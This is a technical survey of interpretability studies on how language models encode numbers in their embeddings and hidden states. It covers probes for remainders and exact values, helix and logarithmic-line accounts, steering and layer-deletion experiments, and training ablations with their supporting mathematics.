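Every score in the table for divisors 2, 5 and 10 is at least 98.4, although the largest model has over 5,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, two of the eight models have no attention, and the tokenizers follow two different schemes. These scores are much better evidence than the spectra, because such a probe works only if the embeddings are arranged by last digit.

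This table covers fewer systems than the survey of spectra, which also includes GPT-OSS, Llama 4, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear. xLSTM would be interesting to test because only the plain LSTM failed the probe test when Fu and colleagues trained their own models.

Scores for the other divisors vary much more, in a pattern consistent with which digits each remainder depends on. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The last two digits determine it for 4, and the last three for 8. The sum of all the digits determines it for 3 and 9, and 7 has no comparably simple rule. The scores for 6 follow those for 3, as expected, because the remainders for 2 and 3 together determine the remainder for 6.

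Many of the scores for 3, 7 and 9 are below zero, meaning the probe did worse than guessing. GPT-2 XL's score of −12.8 for remainders after division by 7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 3%, compared with 14% for random guessing. A likely reason is that the embedding of an unseen number resembles those of its neighbours. If the embedding of 47 is similar to those of 46 and 48, the probe will tend to give 47 one of their remainders, which is wrong because neighbouring numbers never have the same remainder after division by 7.

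The helix's four circles give a linear probe almost no information about a number's remainder after division by 3. Llama 3 8B scores 99.8 on these remainders, so its number embeddings must contain waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula leaves out. They suspected that GPT-J's representations also contain more than the helix. The helix may accurately describe the part of a number's representation that is useful for addition without describing the whole representation.

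### Does scale explain the harder remainders?

DeepSeek-V3 is by far the largest model in the table and the only one with high scores for remainders modulo 7 and 9. Fu and colleagues write that these remainders become readable as scale grows or in newer models, but their figures give this limited support.

The two GPT-2 models give the cleanest comparison of sizes because they have the same number tokens. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as the smaller model but still scores at or below chance on remainders by 3, 7 and 9. In the Llama models, scores for 3 rise with size, from 34.3 to 73.7 to 99.8. But the score for 4 drops from 98.8 in the 3B model to 82.0 in the 8B model, and none of the three can do remainders by 7. The 8B model also belongs to an earlier release than the other two, so the models differ in more than size.

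Comparisons between families are stronger evidence against the theory. Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 for remainders after division by 3, while Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has the same general design and more than twice the parameters, scores 48.5. For division by 9, Mamba scores 30.6 and Falcon-Mamba 3.3. Neither greater size nor a later release explains Mamba's higher scores, since it is smaller and most of a year older. The models also differ in training text and in their sets of number tokens (877 and 999), but the table does not show which of these differences matters.

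Model size alone does not determine scores on the easy divisors either. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, a small amount by current standards, and it scored 63.5 on remainders after division by 5. GPT-2 scores 98.5 with fewer than half as many parameters.

That leaves DeepSeek-V3 as a single data point. The table has no models between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 differs from the smaller models in its data and architecture as well as its size. Larger models also generally have longer embedding vectors, which give a linear probe more directions to use. A fairer test would use a family like Pythia, whose developers trained models of many sizes on the same text. For now, the remainders the helix needs do not seem to depend on scale, at least from 124 million parameters up, and the cause of the other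 remainders is unknown.

### Reading the exact number

Knowing a number's remainder when divided by 10 narrows a number below 1000 to a hundred candidates. Reading the exact number is harder, and for a while language models seemed to store it only roughly. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), Zhu, Dai and Sui trained probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from a model's hidden states. The predictions correlated with the true values but seldom gave the right integer. Exact recovery is a severe test for such a probe because the logarithms of consecutive integers near 500 differ by only 0.003, so a probe can track size very closely and still miss nearly every time.

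Kadlčík and colleagues suspected that the fault lay in the probes. They compared four on the embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, all of which have a token for every integer from 0 to 999. Two of the probes estimate size along a line, one directly and one through the logarithm. The other two treat the task as a choice among a thousand integers. The one that worked best, the sinusoidal probe, computes its scores as

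f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x).

Here x is the embedding, and the learned matrix W_in compresses it to 100 values. S is a fixed table with one column of sine and cosine values for each integer. A second learned matrix, W_out, compresses each column to 100 values. The probe then picks the integer whose compressed column best matches the compressed embedding.

The fixed table lets the sinusoidal probe recognize numbers that were absent from its training data. The table already has a column for 613, for example, so if the model's embeddings follow regular waves, what W_in and W_out learned from other numbers also applies to 613. An ordinary classifier trained without 613 has no information about what the embedding of 613 should look like. The fourth probe works the same way, except that its table holds binary digits (1001100101 for 613) instead of waves. It tests whether waves in particular describe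 the embeddings well, or whether any systematic code would.

In twenty-fold cross-validation, the sinusoidal probe consistently beat the other three and was nearly perfect on most models. On Llama 3 1B it got only four of the thousand tokens wrong: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Guessing would get about one token right. The low accuracy of the earlier probes therefore came more from fitting straight lines than from the language models themselves.

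However, the probe does not test for the four-period helix, because its table contains waves of many periods and W_out can mix them freely. Štefánik and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the earlier paper, later pointed out that the probe does not enforce a strictly sinusoidal structure. Its success shows that number embeddings follow a regular pattern that waves describe well and that is precise enough to identify individual numbers.

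### The exception: OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe performed poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B. When Kadlčík and colleagues plotted its embeddings, they found little of the wave-like regularity they saw in OLMo 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. The Fourier spectrum for OLMo 2 32B was also less sparse, with much more power at the frequencies that contribute little in other models.

OLMo 2 32B is nevertheless very good at arithmetic. It got 0.05% of additions wrong with operands below 500, and 0.37% of subtractions wrong with operands below 1000. OLMo 2 1B got 22% and 28% wrong on the same tests. So regular waves in the embeddings are not necessary for accurate addition.

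OLMo 2 32B's irregular embeddings do not rule out a helix in its hidden states. GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer fit the helix much better than its raw embeddings do, and OLMo 2 32B could likewise form regular waves from irregular embeddings. Embeddings alone cannot show whether it does this or adds by some other method. Size does not explain the irregularity, since Llama 3 70B has more than twice as many parameters and shows clear waves.

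Kadlčík and colleagues also looked for a link between misread embeddings and arithmetic mistakes. They say misread embeddings account for a large portion of errors, which is too strong for the Llama models. In Llama 3 1B, 4.61% of the wrong additions involved a misread addend. The test used addends from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only one of the four misread tokens that could appear, and it occurs in about 0.4% of the sums. Sums with 4 as an addend were therefore around eleven times as common among the errors as among all sums. The same calculation shows no link for subtraction, where the tokens 4, 977 and 999 occur in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.39% of the errors.

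For the three smaller OLMo 2 models, the probe misread an operand in 9% to 41% of errors. These figures are harder to interpret because the share tends to be higher in models where the probe misreads more tokens, which would happen even if the misreadings were unrelated to the errors.

An intervention by Kadlčík and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They adjusted the embeddings of the four misread tokens in Llama 3 1B until they fitted the probe's pattern, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On additions where one of these numbers was an addend or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. On multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. Later layers evidently work somewhat better with embeddings that follow the general pattern. However, most of the errors remained, and four tokens in one model are weak evidence for a general claim.

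### How closely do the embeddings match?

Two models can both have readable remainders and values and still arrange their numbers differently. Štefánik and colleagues tested for such differences with a representational similarity analysis, comparing across models the similarities of all 499,500 pairs of a thousand number tokens. These similarities matched more closely for numbers than for random tokens, both within and between the three families. Random tokens are a weak baseline, though, because they have no natural order. Another ordered set of tokens would have been more informative.

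Štefánik and colleagues also compared models by the frequencies in their embeddings. They compressed each model's embeddings with PCA, applied the Fourier transform, and listed the 63 strongest frequencies. They scored each pair of models by intersection over union, the number of frequencies on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two models that shared 42 of their 63 frequencies, for example, would score 42/84, or 50%. Every pair scored 100% for number tokens, but the agreement disappeared for random tokens.

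A transform over a thousand numbers has about 500 distinct frequencies, so two lists of 63 drawn at random would score about 7%. Perfect agreement among eight models is therefore striking, but it depends on the length of the list. Lists that included every frequency would agree perfectly for any tokens. Models with the same top 63 may also rank them differently, so their top tens could differ.

The models may agree perfectly on a list of about this length because they all encode a number's size and its last two digits, which the helix also encodes. Any pattern that depends only on the last two digits is a sum of waves at no more than 50 frequencies (0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.50). A few very slow waves for overall size would bring the list to roughly 60. This is a guess about what the 63 frequencies are.

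The overlap score alone cannot show that the models represent more than a number's size. Models that represented only size would also agree with one another, because they would all rank the slowest waves highest. The individual spectra rule this out because they have isolated peaks at shorter periods.

The Phi family matched the others less well in the similarity analysis, even though its top 63 frequencies were the same. This could happen if Phi uses the same waves at different relative strengths, since the strong waves largely determine which numbers are most alike. The weaker match does not seem to reduce accuracy. Phi 4 15B was the only model that made no errors in either of Kadlčík and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

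Štefánik and colleagues' phrase "almost perfectly universal" is a fair summary for the models they compared, but the selection favoured that result. They left out models above 30 billion parameters, which excluded OLMo 2 32B, the one model in which the earlier study had found the pattern missing. All eight models are also English-centred. A model's number embeddings depend on the text around the numbers, which differs between languages even though most write digits the same way.

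The choice of tokenizers matters even more. All three families have tokens for the same thousand integers, so their models had to learn embeddings for the same numbers. Fu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 and Mamba show that at least the remainders can be readable without a complete set of number tokens. It is not known whether those two models' embeddings also match Llama's in their similarity structure, but this would be easy to test on the numbers they have in common. Models such as Gemma 2, Qwen and Mistral split numbers into single digits, so any comparison of larger numbers has to use their hidden states.

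## Reading numbers from the hidden layers of different models

A regular pattern in a model's number embeddings need not survive once the layers start mixing in context. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, followed the pattern through the hidden layers of six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. (That paper is an early version of the one that calls number representations almost perfectly universal.)

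### A probe that learns its own waves

They started from Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe, which has a fixed table of waves, and later built a version that learns the waves themselves. Its score for a candidate integer n is

score(n) = Σ aⱼ · sin(fⱼn + φⱼ) · (W_in x)ⱼ, summed over the waves j,

where x is the hidden state, W_in is a learned matrix that takes one reading from x for each wave, and aⱼ, fⱼ and φⱼ are that wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. The probe picks the integer with the highest score.

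Suppose two of the waves have period 10 and are a quarter of a period apart, and W_in extracts the matching circle from the hidden state for 47. Together, the two waves add a multiple of cos(2π(n − 47)/10) to the score of n. This term is equally large for 37, 47 and 57, so waves with other periods are needed to distinguish them. A penalty during training shrinks the amplitudes of waves the probe doesn't need, which made it more accurate on unseen numbers. Like the original, this probe does not test specifically for the helix's four periods, since its frequencies can take any value.

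To test numbers in ordinary text as well as in sums, Štefánik and colleagues collected about 700,000 passages from eight datasets of maths problems, recipes, dates and medical diagnosis codes. They replaced the numbers with random integers that have their own tokens, because otherwise 2 would have appeared far more often than 613 in the probes' training data. They trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on 100 integers left out of its training data.

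The probes identified the exact integer more than 90% of the time for most combinations of model and layer, and more than 70% of the time for all but three. Nearly all the scores below 80% came from a model's first or last layer. On simple additions, the sinusoidal probe read the second addend more accurately than the other types of probe.

The probes' success on unseen integers is the informative result, because a hidden state at the token 47 is bound to contain that token's identity.

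### Transfer between contexts and layers

In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text worked about as well on arithmetic prompts as on text. Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did well on other arithmetic prompts but much worse on text. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that varied contexts act as a regularizer, keeping the probe from relying on coincidental patterns in its training data. In prompts of the form "x₁ + x₂", almost nothing changes except the numbers, so a probe can use any direction that varies with the number, even one that also varies with the ingredient in a recipe. Training on recipes, dates and word problems penalizes such directions.

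*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found the same weakness in probes for a number's size. Its linear probes on Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3% on questions with a fixed wording, but 19% on scientific papers. Even within the fixed wording, R² fell to 0.56 when a probe trained on ordinary decimals was tested on scientific notation, and to 0.34 in the reverse case. A single probe trained on both notations reached 0.998. The hidden states therefore did have a direction common to the two notations, but training a probe on only one notation does not favor that direction.

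Probes also transfer between layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer works very well on nearby layers, except at the two ends of the model. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out. In three models, the probes scored between 95% and 100% when that layer was an intermediate one.

Much of this consistency comes from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. If a layer adds little that concerns the number, the old information stays in place. In Llama 3.2 1B, the attention output largely breaks the wave pattern and the MLP restores much of it, but the residual stream contributes most to keeping the representation stable. The transfer is therefore good evidence that layers share a format, but it does not show that each layer uses the number.

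The input and output layers of Llama 3.2 1B differ from the intermediate layers partly in that they spread a number over more waves, while the intermediate layers rely on a few. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the extra waves help to keep tokens apart when the model picks one. A simpler reason may also apply to the last layer, where the current number matters only as far as it helps to predict the next token.

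### Numbers of several tokens

The numbers so far were each a single token. To test longer numbers, Štefánik and colleagues inserted random integers of two to six tokens into BBC news stories and probed the hidden state at each integer's final token for each of the earlier tokens. For example, Llama 3.2 1B splits 16247385 into 162|473|85, so they tested whether 162 and 473 could be recovered from the state at 85.

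A probe can recover the immediately preceding token of a number from the hidden state with 99% accuracy. Accuracy falls quickly in numbers longer than three tokens and is close to zero for the token five places back. The comparison probe also recovered earlier words from hidden states, but less accurately. A model that holds several tokens of a large number at once has the number's parts, but not necessarily its value on a single scale.

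Fu and colleagues probed for remainders instead of chunks. For numbers up to 999,999, they trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state in each model's middle layer. The table gives Cohen's kappa as a percentage, and its second column lists the number of single-token numbers below 1000.

| Model | Number tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
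| GPT-2 XL | 819 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1000 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1000 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1000 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

Fu and colleagues call this a harder test than the one on embeddings because the last token does not determine the whole number. But that token often determines the remainder. If they sampled evenly, about 90% of the numbers had six digits. Llama 3 splits these into two chunks of three, such as 347|231, and the second chunk is the remainder after division by 1000. A probe that only recognized the last token would be right about 90% of the time, roughly what the three Llama models score.

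GPT-2 is the more convincing case. It has no token for 181 of the integers below 1000, so roughly 18% of long numbers must end in a token of one or two digits. A probe limited to the last token would fall well short of GPT-2's 98.1, so the model must have combined digits from different tokens. The same reasoning applies to Mamba, which has to carry the earlier digits in its running summary. Remainders after division by 10,000 would be a clean test for all seven models, but Fu and colleagues give no scores for them, though they write that these remainders are also readable.

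Accuracy in reading remainders after division by 7 stays at chance everywhere. A six-digit number has the same remainder as its second half minus its first half, because 1001 is a multiple of 7. For 347,231, the difference is 231 − 347 = −116, which leaves a remainder of 3. But a model would first need the remainders of both halves, and the embeddings of these seven models barely encode them. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings do encode them, but the table does not include that model.

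### Steering wrong answers

A probe that reads numbers accurately may rely on information that the model does not use. Štefánik and colleagues therefore also optimized number vectors to fit the probe's waves more closely, and found that steering the model with these vectors can reduce its arithmetic errors. This suggests that the model's output depends at least partly on the directions that the probe reads, but it does not separate the effect of the waves from that of anything else in the optimized vectors.

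Probes can also follow an answer as it forms. In Llama 3.2 3B, the number the probe reads generally moves closer to the correct answer from layer to layer, but some layers undo a correct result. Among the problems the model got wrong, Štefánik and colleagues found the right answer in an earlier layer for 94.4% of divisions, 56.8% of subtractions and 26.3% of multiplications.

The figure for division looks too high, because a model with many layers gives the probe many chances to hit the right number, and integer division often has small answers that are easier to hit by luck. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. They deleted, one at a time, the three layers that most often spoiled correct divisions, and each deletion reduced division errors by 27% to 64%. For multiplication, only one of three deletions helped, raising accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. They later cautioned that the probes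 find very few correct answers in the lower layers, which limits the method.

### A line or a compressed line

Other researchers describe the representation of numbers in similar hidden states as a line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B sums of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. The predictions of their linear probes closely tracked the addends at every layer. They argue that the encoding is linear because small neural networks did no better.

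The probes were linear, but they predicted the logarithm of each number, so 10 is as far from 20 on the probe's scale as 1000 is from 2000. Zhu, Dai and Sui took logarithms to keep the regression stable over such a wide range, and did not set out to compare logarithmic with even spacing.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) compared different models in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They took the numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of 40 numbers around 100, 1000 and higher powers of ten, and put each number in a prompt that invites the model to repeat it. They then reduced the hidden states to one dimension and fitted β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows. A linear scale would give a β of 10, because each gap in value is ten times the last. A logarithmic scale would give 1, and anything lower means stronger compression than a logarithm.

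They did the reduction with both PCA and partial least squares (PLS). PCA ignores the numbers' values, whereas PLS finds a direction that varies with a target, here the number itself. Each β in the table comes from the layer where its method fitted best.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
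| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In Mistral 7B, PCA finds an almost exactly logarithmic number line, while PLS finds spacing wider than linear, although the PLS estimate is very imprecise (±8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more because, they argue, PLS stretches the line to fit its target. That seems right, since when the raw values span several powers of ten, PLS favors a direction that separates the largest numbers from the rest. But in Llama 3.1 8B, PCA's main direction hardly keeps the numbers in order (a rank correlation of 0.41), so the β for that model means little.

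In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1000, without picking a direction. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at every layer he tested in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the best Llama layers, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 with linear spacing.

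A model that represented only how many digits a number has would produce a similar pattern, because the number of digits grows with the logarithm. Zhu, Dai and Sui saw signs of this in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where the probe gave numbers of the same length nearly the same value. But digit count does not seem to explain the pattern fully. In Cacioli's analysis, the logarithm of the number explained 55–63% of the variation in distances by itself, compared with 8–15% for the digit count.

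### One vector, several descriptions

None of this conflicts with circles. Take an invented model that represents n with three coordinates:

v(n) = [log₂ n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)].

The number 47 is at (5.55, −0.31, −0.95), 57 at (5.83, −0.31, −0.95), 48 at (5.58, 0.31, −0.95) and 470 at (8.88, 1, 0). The vector for 47 is closer to that for 57 (0.28 away) than to that for 48 (0.62), as on a helix. But both distances are tiny beside the 3.7 between 47 and 470, most of which comes from the logarithm. What a researcher reports about this model depends on the numbers and the method:

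| Numbers tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000, spread evenly over the logarithmic scale | PCA, first direction | A logarithmic line |
| 40 to 59 | PCA, first two directions | A circle of period 10 |
| 40 to 59 | Straight-line fit to the first coordinate | An evenly spaced line (R² = 0.997) |
| Either set | Linear probe for the last digit | Separable remainders |

To reconcile the linear and logarithmic accounts, Cacioli points out that a logarithm is almost straight over a narrow range. The logarithm also varies so little over such a range that the circle dominates. From 1 to 1000, however, a straight line accounts for only 76% of the variation in the first coordinate.

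The samples behind the logarithmic accounts were also poorly suited to finding circles. AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged over each group of 40 consecutive numbers, which go round the T = 10 circle exactly four times, so their positions on it cancel out, as they do for periods 2 and 5. Cacioli used 17 numbers from 10 upwards, and all of them except the number 15 end in 0 and therefore share one point on each of these circles. He planned to test for periodic structure only if the line-based models fitted badly. They fitted well enough that he never ran the test, so his statement that there was no evidence of leftover periodic encoding carries little weight.

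The choice of range does not fully explain the conflicting results. A logarithmic line from 1 to 99 would have 10 at its midpoint, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that position along the main direction in GPT-J increases roughly linearly from 0 to 99, which is hard to reconcile with logarithmic spacing. GPT-J may differ from the models in the logarithmic studies, or the compression may occur mainly between numbers of different digit lengths. Measuring both spacing and circles for every integer from 0 to 999 in the same hidden states would settle the matter for Llama 3, but nobody seems to have done this.

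### Whether models use the line

The causal evidence for the line is weaker than that for the helix. Zhu, Dai and Sui shifted Mistral 7B's hidden states along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 while it answered four-digit additions. The model gave a larger number 73% of the time, with any increase counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515, so the direction influences the size of the answer but doesn't set it precisely.

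The value a probe decodes from an addend's hidden state may not be the value the model adds. A probe can decode 567 from the hidden state at the 7 in 5678. Zhu, Dai and Sui replaced that hidden state with the one from the same position in 9999, from which a probe would decode 999. If Mistral used the decoded value, the sum with 1234 should have changed by thousands. Instead, it changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9.

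Cacioli shifted hidden states along a direction for the logarithm of size while models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, this changed the probability of an answer about four times as much as random shifts did, but only by 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the spacing between quantities was most clearly logarithmic, the effect was barely larger than that of a random shift. Later layers may still use size in a way that shifting along one direction cannot detect.

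Yuchi and colleagues found an even wider gap between what a probe can read from a model's hidden states and what the model answers. They asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear probe on Mistral 7B's hidden states got 96.4% of these comparisons right, while the model's own answers were right 50.0% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The model nearly always chose the second number. Fine-tuning on such questions raised its accuracy to 95.7%, or to 99.3% when the training also rewarded hidden states from which the probe could read the comparison. Across seven models, that extra reward improved accuracy by about three percentage points on average, though Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse.

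## Training experiments on data, architecture and optimizer

Published models differ in training text, architecture, optimizer and size at once, so comparing them cannot show why remainders are easy to read from some number embeddings and hard to read from others. Fu and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. Their standard model is a 12-layer transformer with 320 million parameters, 131 million of them in the embedding table. They trained on a sample of about 10 billion tokens from educational web pages and altered this text in some runs. Every run used the same tokenizer, which has a token for each integer from 0 to 999.

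An LSTM trained on this text had more prominent Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe on its embeddings predicted the last digit of unseen numbers no better than chance. A linear probe on the transformer's embeddings reached a kappa of 85.4%. Counts of how often each number appears in text also have these spikes, as the survey of spectra showed.

### Why a count of numbers has spikes

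The counts have spikes because writers favour round numbers. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, analysed Dutch, English, German and French text and found that a number's frequency depends heavily on its size and roundness. They related roundness to three arithmetical properties, 10-ness, 5-ness and 2-ness. To predict how often a number occurs in any context, they added 2½-ness, which covers quarters of powers of ten such as 25 and 250. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and also list size among the four main factors that affect frequency.

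These preferences match the periods of the spikes. If every multiple of 10 occurs somewhat more often than its neighbours, the extra occurrences are evenly spaced, ten apart, and their Fourier transform has equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Extra occurrences of multiples of 5 raise the peaks at 5 and 5/2 further, and extra occurrences of even numbers raise the peak at 2. Larger numbers also generally occur less often than smaller ones, which adds mostly long-period components.

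A number's count contains very little information about its last digit, though. Neither 43 nor 47 is round, so a probe can hardly use their counts to tell a final 3 from a final 7. Even roundness is hard to infer from a count, because a small unround number can be as common as a large round one.

Training also pushes a language model to encode these counts in its embeddings. In Fu and colleagues' models, the embedding table supplies the input vectors and also helps determine the output, because the logit for each possible next token depends on how well that token's embedding matches the final hidden state. For common numbers to get higher logits overall, their embeddings have to differ from those of rare numbers along some direction, and the spectrum of positions along that direction will have the same spikes as the spectrum of the counts. This explanation is plausible, though nobody traced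 the mechanism inside the models. It fits the LSTM well, because the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the counts. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's embeddings contain little about numbers beyond how common they are.

### Scatter between classes and within them

To make the difference between a spike and a readable remainder exact, Fu and colleagues use two quantities from discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling groups apart. Sort N numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T. Let μᵣ be the average embedding in class r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. The between-class scatter measures how far apart the class averages lie:

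S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ, summed over r = 0, …, T − 1.

The within-class scatter measures how far the individual numbers stray from the average of their own class:

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, summed over every n, with r = n mod T.

Both are matrices because embeddings can spread more in some directions than in others. The trace (Tr) of each matrix is the total spread over all directions.

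Let Φ_T be the Fourier power at period T and its harmonics, added together:

Φ_T = Σ ‖F(ℓ/T)‖², summed over ℓ = 1, …, T − 1.

For T = 10, this sum covers the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. If T divides N exactly, then

Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N.

Averaging the embeddings of the numbers that end in 7 shows why. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so averaging preserves it and its harmonics. Every other wave in the transform takes values around its whole cycle as the numbers go up in tens, and these values cancel in the average. The ten class averages, one for each last digit, therefore contain only the waves counted in Φ₁₀ and a shared constant. The power in all the other waves goes into the scatter within the classes.

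High power at period 10 therefore means that the ten averages are spread apart. A probe works only if the individual numbers also stay close to their averages, which Φ₁₀ does not measure.

The one-value toy embedding from the comparison of pretrained models shows how large the gap can be. Its general formula is

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T and rounded down. With T = 10, N = 1000 and A = 5, two choices of B give these results:

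| Quantity | B = 0.03 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier power Φ₁₀ | 206,250 | 206,250 |
| Between-class scatter | 206.25 | 206.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | 2,083,125 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | at most 10.9% |

The ten class averages are always 5 apart, so the between-class scatter is A²(T² − 1)/12 = 206.25 for any B. The within-class scatter is 833.25 · B², which grows by a factor of almost three million between the two columns.

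The limit of 10.9% follows from counting. A linear classifier with ten possible answers can divide a line into at most ten stretches, and it gives the same answer throughout each stretch. With B = 50, the numbers lie along the line in their usual order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. Any given answer is right once in each run, which makes 100 correct answers. Each of the nine boundaries between stretches can add at most one more, for a maximum of 109 out of 1000.

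With B = 50, the formula also simplifies to e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line. A model that placed its numbers along a straight line would therefore have substantial power at period 10 without any circle. But it would not have a spike there in the usual sense, because the power of a straight line falls smoothly as frequency rises. Fu and colleagues' proof covers the amount of power but not the visible peaks that need explaining.

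Their conclusion holds for peaks too. At B = 21, which they also plot, the power at period 10 is nearly six times the power at the neighbouring frequencies. Numbers with the same last digit lie 21 units apart, so a stretch of length L contains at most L/21 + 1 of them. The whole line is 2,124 units long, so ten stretches give at most 111 correct answers, or 11.1%.

The second half of the theorem, that no linear probe can beat chance if Φ_T is zero, is slightly overstated. The proof shows only that the class averages coincide, and classes with the same average can still be distributed differently. For example, if the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 are at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, so there is no power at period 2. Yet a probe that answers "even" for every negative value gets four of the six right. The proof does imply that no linear probe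 can be perfect, because a perfect one would have to assign each class average to its own class, which is impossible when the averages are the same point. The error doesn't affect the experiments, since every system in the study has the spikes.

Real embeddings have about a thousand directions, and a probe can ignore the ones in which the classes overlap. The relevant figure is therefore the Fisher discriminant, the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction. In the toy example it is 275 for B = 0.03 and 0.0001 for B = 50. Fu and colleagues proved that

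Φ_T / ((T − 1) · N · λ_max) ≤ Fisher discriminant ≤ Φ_T / (N · λ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest within-class variances in any direction. If numbers in the same class vary a thousand times more in some directions than in others, the two bounds for T = 10 differ by a factor of 9,000, and the spectrum cannot narrow them down because it adds up the power from all directions. The LSTM is an extreme case. Its power at period 10 is greater than the transformer's, but its Fisher discriminant is about a hundred times smaller.

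### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues then tested which property of the text makes remainders readable. They kept the transformer the same and each time removed one kind of information about numbers from its training. The table gives the kappa of a linear probe for the last digit.

| Change to the training | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight number tokens per segment | 77.2% |
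| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two number tokens per segment | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.3% |
| One number token per segment | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.3% |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers resampled at random | Chance |

None of these changes made a noticeable difference to the Fourier spectrum.

In the last row, which is the cleanest result, Fu and colleagues replaced each number token with a random draw from all the number tokens in the text, so "Chapter 12" might become "Chapter 400". This kept common numbers common but removed everything else a model could learn about a number from its context. The spikes survived, but the remainders became unreadable. Frequency alone is therefore enough to produce the spikes in a trained transformer, but not to make the remainders readable.

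Kappa depends partly on the words near a number. The swapped condition kept each document's words but replaced its number tokens with a run of number tokens from elsewhere in the collection, in their original order. A list such as 10, 20, 30 could stay intact but appear in a recipe instead of a price list. Kappa fell from 85.4% to 28.8% under this condition.

Other numbers in the passage also contribute. To test this, Fu and colleagues kept the text unchanged but divided each training sequence into segments, with boundaries midway between number tokens, and prevented the model from using anything outside the current segment. With one number token per segment, the model could never relate two numbers to each other, and kappa fell to 45.0%. Allowing eight per segment reversed most of that drop.

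The segments also limit how much text the model sees, because a segment contains only a few words where numbers are close together. Limiting the context to 64 tokens, with no rule about numbers, lowers the score by 13 points, so some of the fall to 45.0% could come from lost text. The one-number rule also splits a number such as 2164, which takes up two tokens, across different segments. What Fu and colleagues call interaction between numbers therefore includes interaction between the pieces of a single long number.

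The result for a context of two tokens is surprisingly high, because that model trained on isolated pairs of tokens and could learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Fu and colleagues do not say which neighbouring tokens help. Ordinal suffixes are one candidate, since "st" follows 41, "nd" follows 42 and "rd" follows 43, with exceptions such as 11th. But "th" follows all the other last digits, so ordinals could not help the model distinguish numbers ending in 6 from those ending in 7.

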